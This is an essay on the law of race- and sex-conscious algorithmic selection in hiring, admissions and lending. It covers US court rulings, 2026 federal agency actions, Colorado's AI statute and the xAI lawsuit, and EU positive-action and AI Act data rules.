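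Under *Ricci*, the timing of a model search matters. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to all races. A firm that compares fifty blind models on past applicants and picks one before it scores anyone new is still designing its test. If it scores this year's applicants, dislikes the racial mix and switches to another model, it is in the same position as New Haven. Applicants who scored high under the old model could show that they lost their places because of the racial mix of the results.

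### Harvard, and equal rules for the majority

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most of the consideration of race in admissions that *Grutter* had allowed. The majority held that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, that their programmes used race as a negative and as a stereotype, and that the programmes had no end point. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that admissions are zero-sum, so a plus for some applicants is a minus for others. The parameter λ in Nilforoshan and colleagues' formula would address the complaint about measurement, but it gives race a value in every decision, which the majority would not accept.

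Admissions staff may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, as long as they give credit for the applicant's courage or determination, not for race. The Court warned universities against using essays to restore the system it had ruled unlawful. Software makes that warning harder to follow, because a language model that reads essays could learn to raise the score of every applicant who mentions discrimination, and a university might notice only if it ran an audit.

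The ruling's implications for blocked paths are still in dispute. In 2020 the school board that runs Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for pupils from every middle school. The new rules didn't mention race, but the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito. Considering an applicant's school instead of race is the main option left for universities that want to offset unequal schooling, and the legality of such rules depends on how far judges will look into the motives behind them.

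In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that the department had passed her over and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Several appeals courts had required extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Mark's claim therefore needs no more proof than Nora's would. On this reading of Title VII, the sign on the arrow from A to D is irrelevant, as Newton and Cohen hold and Dworkin does not. *Ames* did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, and it did not concern corrections or model searches.

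In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained causation under Title VII as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A name-swap audit does the same, so the ruling matters for language models that favour women or minority applicants without anyone having asked them to. But disparate treatment also requires a discriminatory motive, which an employer may lack if it does not know of the preference. An employer that keeps the model because of the preference has such a motive.

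### Scholars on race-aware model building

Three law articles published between 2020 and 2022 disagree about how much room this law leaves for fairer algorithms. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), took the most permissive view. He argued that an employer's race-aware fairness constraint can be a voluntary plan of the kind *Weber* and *Johnson* allow, and that neither *Ricci* nor the 1991 ban should prevent it. He also thought some constraints adopted by public bodies would survive constitutional review, and he recommended formally race-neutral methods, such as choosing models that do not use race with their racial results in mind.

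In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang thought the university cases ruled out that position because, after *Gratz*, a fairness constraint looks like a quantitative weight for race, whatever its purpose. They found a narrower justification in the cases on government contracts. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that reserved 30% of contract value for minority firms, but accepted that a city could use race to remedy discrimination for which it had evidence. Ho and Xiang concluded that an institution may correct the part of a gap that its own past discrimination caused.

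Ho and Xiang's approach turns a legal question into a causal one. Suppose that a public employer's biased interviewers caused four points of a ten-point gap in scores, and that unequal schools caused the other six. The approach would justify a correction of four points, but someone would have to estimate that number, which is difficult because it depends on finding the right causal graph. The correction would also leave out the six points caused by unequal schools, so it would not reflect Hellman's duty not to compound that injustice.

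In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objected to calling all race-conscious work on algorithms affirmative action. A developer may consider race when removing a misleading variable, collecting better data on a neglected group or predicting job performance instead of past hiring decisions, without giving anyone a preference. Kim regards these as ordinary improvements to a flawed process, and argues that applicants who did well under the old process are not entitled to keep it. In her view, only measures that treat individuals differently because of race need the special defence that *Weber* provides.

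The Harvard ruling weakened Bent's constitutional argument the most, because it condemned flexible uses of race as well as mechanical ones. It confirmed Ho and Xiang's reading of the university cases. It also left their alternative open in a narrow form, because the majority still allowed race-based remedies for specific, identified violations of the law. The ruling weakened Kim's argument the least, because that argument relies on the distinction in *Ricci* between designing a test and reacting to its results. The Court has not withdrawn that distinction, but the federal government attacked it in 2026.

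### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Justice Department lawyers advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its rules on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), those rules punish unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination, and sets three conditions:

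- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school diplomas are presumptively job-related.
- **Causation.** The plaintiff must show that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must identify another practice that has less impact and works equally well, including on cost.

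The last condition would weaken the legal pressure to search for better models. The lender's alternative model, for example, raised the ratio of approval rates from 0.80 to 0.89 but ranked borrowers 1% less accurately. If an employer rejected a similar trade-off, the plaintiff would lose because the alternative would not be equally effective. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that a reasonable debate over an alternative's cost or effectiveness is enough to protect the employer.

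The opinion is hard to reconcile with the case that created disparate-impact doctrine. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on aptitude tests for its better jobs. Census figures showed that 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful because nobody had shown that they predicted performance, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office now lists diplomas and aptitude tests as presumptively valid. It argues that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was serious because the company had segregated jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true of the company, but the Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at consequences, "not simply the motivation",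 and Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

The Office also goes beyond *Ricci* by arguing that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Read broadly, this would prohibit an employer from comparing results by race when choosing among race-blind models. But Title VII makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, and an employer cannot identify that practice without comparing results by group. A narrower reading would permit a firm to compare models for that purpose, but not to sacrifice accuracy for racial balance.

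On open preferences, the Office concludes that the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines are unlawful. Those guidelines let employers adopt goals and timetables after a reasonable self-analysis, without first establishing a violation of the law. The Office does not say that *Weber* and *Johnson* are no longer good law, but it notes arguments that *Ames* and the Harvard ruling have weakened them. It maintains that, at a minimum, a race-based remedy must address specific past discrimination. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It also cites *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), in which an appeals court held that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

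The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and changes neither the statute nor the case law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) also notes. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly forty years old. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the agency consider the opinion a risk to employers. The Justice Department told businesses that using tests and background checks would not violate Title VII merely because results differ between groups. An employer who therefore stops testing a scoring model for such differences may still lose to a private plaintiff if the judge applies *Griggs* as written.

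### Credit rules since July 2026

Federal rules used to give private firms more explicit permission to use race in lending than in any other field. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows special-purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, and the regulation let a programme require its members to share a characteristic such as race or sex. A bank could therefore offer loans only to Black-owned businesses, which in a causal model is a reversed edge with its own cut-off.

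The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau closed most of this route in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the changes. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A for-profit programme based on another protected characteristic, such as religion, needs evidence for each borrower that the lender's actual standards would have excluded that person because of the shared characteristic, and evidence of worse terms is no longer enough. Suppose a bank refuses applicants with credit scores below 620 and charges high rates to those scoring between 620 and 680. Such a programme could once have offered a borrower at 650 a cheaper loan, but under the new rule it can help only people the bank would turn away.

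Programmes aimed at particular places or income levels remain lawful, so in a causal graph a lender may act on a mediator but not on the protected attribute A. The rule also limits the choice of mediator, because a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment if it works as a proxy designed or applied to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. A lender may therefore lower its cut-off in certain postcodes because they are poor, but not to raise approvals for one race, even though the two programmes might approve exactly the same people.

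The Bureau also removed the "effects test", the main federal reason for lenders to look for less discriminatory models, from its regulation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns lenders against abandoning these searches. Courts need not defer to the Bureau's reading of the Act, and private borrowers can still sue under it. New York and Illinois also have fair-lending laws that allow claims based on effects. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule appeared, and 21 state attorneys general had opposed the change.

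### Colorado's exemption and its repeal

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad US state law on AI in consequential decisions. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The term excluded, among other uses, systems that a company used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

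xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued in April 2026. xAI (2026) called the law an effort to embed the state's preferred views in AI systems. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one that the exemption wrote discrimination into law. The federal government joined the case on 24 April. It was alleging, as the Justice Department (2026) summarized its case, that the state violated equal protection both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by excusing discrimination that advances diversity.

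The attack on the exemption overstated what the exemption covers. Expanding a pool means advertising more widely or inviting more people to apply, which happens before anyone is scored, so the wording does not cover a ten-point bonus in the selection itself. The complaint about the duty of care is stronger. The government argued that a company facing liability for unequal outputs would adjust its system until the disparities vanished, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". A company could instead defend a disparity as justified, but the worry has some basis in theory, because employers in Coate and Loury's model lower their standards to meet a required rate.

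No court has ruled on xAI's claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that suspends enforcement of the Colorado law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and on 14 May the governor signed one, Senate Bill 26-189. xAI must file its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and the court's docket showed no request by mid-November. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggests that the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot.

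The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt rules before then, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses would see the final version only shortly before that date. If the office adopts the rules on 20 December, xAI will have until 17 January to file, so no one will enforce the law for a time after it takes effect.

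Senate Bill 26-189 drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the exemption. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that existing state discrimination law now applies to automated decisions, with liability divided between developer and deployer according to fault. Neither party may use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. So if a language model favours women without being instructed to, the developer and the employer that relied on it may each be liable for their share.

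The rest of the law concerns disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* lists a deployer's duties to someone such as Mark if the system materially influenced his rejection. Within 30 days, the deployer must explain the decision and the software's role in it. Mark can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a person who has authority to override the result and does not simply defer to it. The deployer need not reveal source code or model weights, so Mark might learn that a score decided his case without learning that it contained a preference.

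The Federal Trade Commission objected even to this version. In July it proposed a policy statement under which the law might conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices, because developers who fear liability could alter accurate outputs. But when a test underestimates a group, correcting for that makes the scores more accurate.

Other states have different rules. Texas requires proof of intent for discrimination claims under its AI law, so the law does not cover indirect causal paths. Connecticut lets courts count an employer's own bias testing in its favour, which gives employers a reason to test.

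### Europe: ties, but not automatic priority

European Union law similarly bans direct discrimination but allows narrow forms of positive action. The Court of Justice set the limits in three sex discrimination cases.

- ***Kalanke* (1995).** Bremen gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. A man who had lost a promotion in the city's parks department challenged the rule, and the Court held that absolute and unconditional priority goes beyond promoting equal opportunities.
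- ***Marschall* (1997).** North Rhine-Westphalia had almost the same rule for public posts such as teaching, but with a clause that let reasons specific to a man tilt the balance in his favour. The Court accepted it, provided that officials assess each candidate objectively.
- ***Abrahamsson* (2000).** Swedish universities had to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one, unless the difference was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The Court rejected this, even for a limited number of posts. It allowed a preference only between candidates of equal or nearly equal merit.

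Under these rulings a ten-point bonus fails, and so would the preference for Nora at 65 over Mark at 69, unless scores four points apart count as nearly equal. What counts as nearly equal matters more with software, which ranks people to several decimal places and almost never produces a tie. If preparation accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, as in the earlier example, and two applicants from the same group score 65 and 69, there is about a 29% chance that the lower scorer is better prepared. A selector could use that uncertainty to set a band of scores that are treated as equal.

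A band of scores treated as equal can be too wide to be lawful. The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 allows a preference between equally qualified candidates. Cheshire Police treated all 127 applicants who had passed its recruitment stages as equal, then favoured those with protected characteristics. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that reaching a pass mark does not make candidates equally qualified, and upheld the claim of Matthew Furlong, a White heterosexual man whom the force had rejected. A selector who set a low cut-off and then chose by group among everybody above it would face the same objection. *Marschall* also makes full automation difficult, because some person or procedure must be able to notice individual reasons that favour a candidate outside the preferred group.

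EU law is also stricter than US law about preferences an employer did not choose. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that a victim of direct sex discrimination need not prove fault. An employer whose language model scores identical CVs higher under women's names may therefore be liable without knowing about the pattern.

### Metrics that preserve bias

Positive action cases concern what an employer may do for a disadvantaged group. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell asked in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) whether common fairness tests do too little. They call a metric bias-preserving if a perfect predictor of existing outcomes would always pass it. Equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, is one such metric. They call metrics without this property, such as demographic parity, bias-transforming.

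Suppose, in the example with the ten-point gap, that the test is exact and a university counts applicants with a preparation above 80 as qualified. That covers 15.9% of the advantaged group and 2.3% of the other. A perfect predictor picks exactly those people. It satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group, yet it selects the advantaged group at about seven times the rate of the other. Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, meaning real equality of opportunity as well as equal treatment, so a developer who chooses a bias-preserving metric should have to justify accepting the existing gap.

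Their argument is persuasive about tests for discrimination and less so about remedies. A metric can reveal a gap that a selector must justify, but if the selector then enforces demographic parity through different cut-offs for men and women, *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson* apply. Under both lines of authority, a selector can defensibly use a bias-transforming metric to find the gap and then change criteria that apply to everybody, for example by dropping a requirement that the job does not need. This is the European counterpart of a search among blind models. It carries less legal risk than such a search does in the United States, because EU law forbids unjustified indirect discrimination and no agency is trying to reduce that ban to a search for hidden motives.

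### Sensitive data for finding bias

Both the metrics and the searches require data on who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, admissions and credit scoring. These providers may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, and record why they needed the special categories. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

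Under the 2024 text, an employer that buys a scoring model from a vendor cannot use the exception to test the model on its own applicants' ethnicity data, because it is a deployer, not a provider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a, which would also cover companies that use high-risk systems and those that build or use other kinds of AI.

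Both texts permit a use of data without specifying which gaps count as bias. A provider who learns that a test underestimates one ethnic group can rely on the exception to correct the test. If the provider instead learns that the test is accurate and the group is less prepared, adding points for ethnicity to close the gap is positive action, and the permission to hold the data does not make that lawful.
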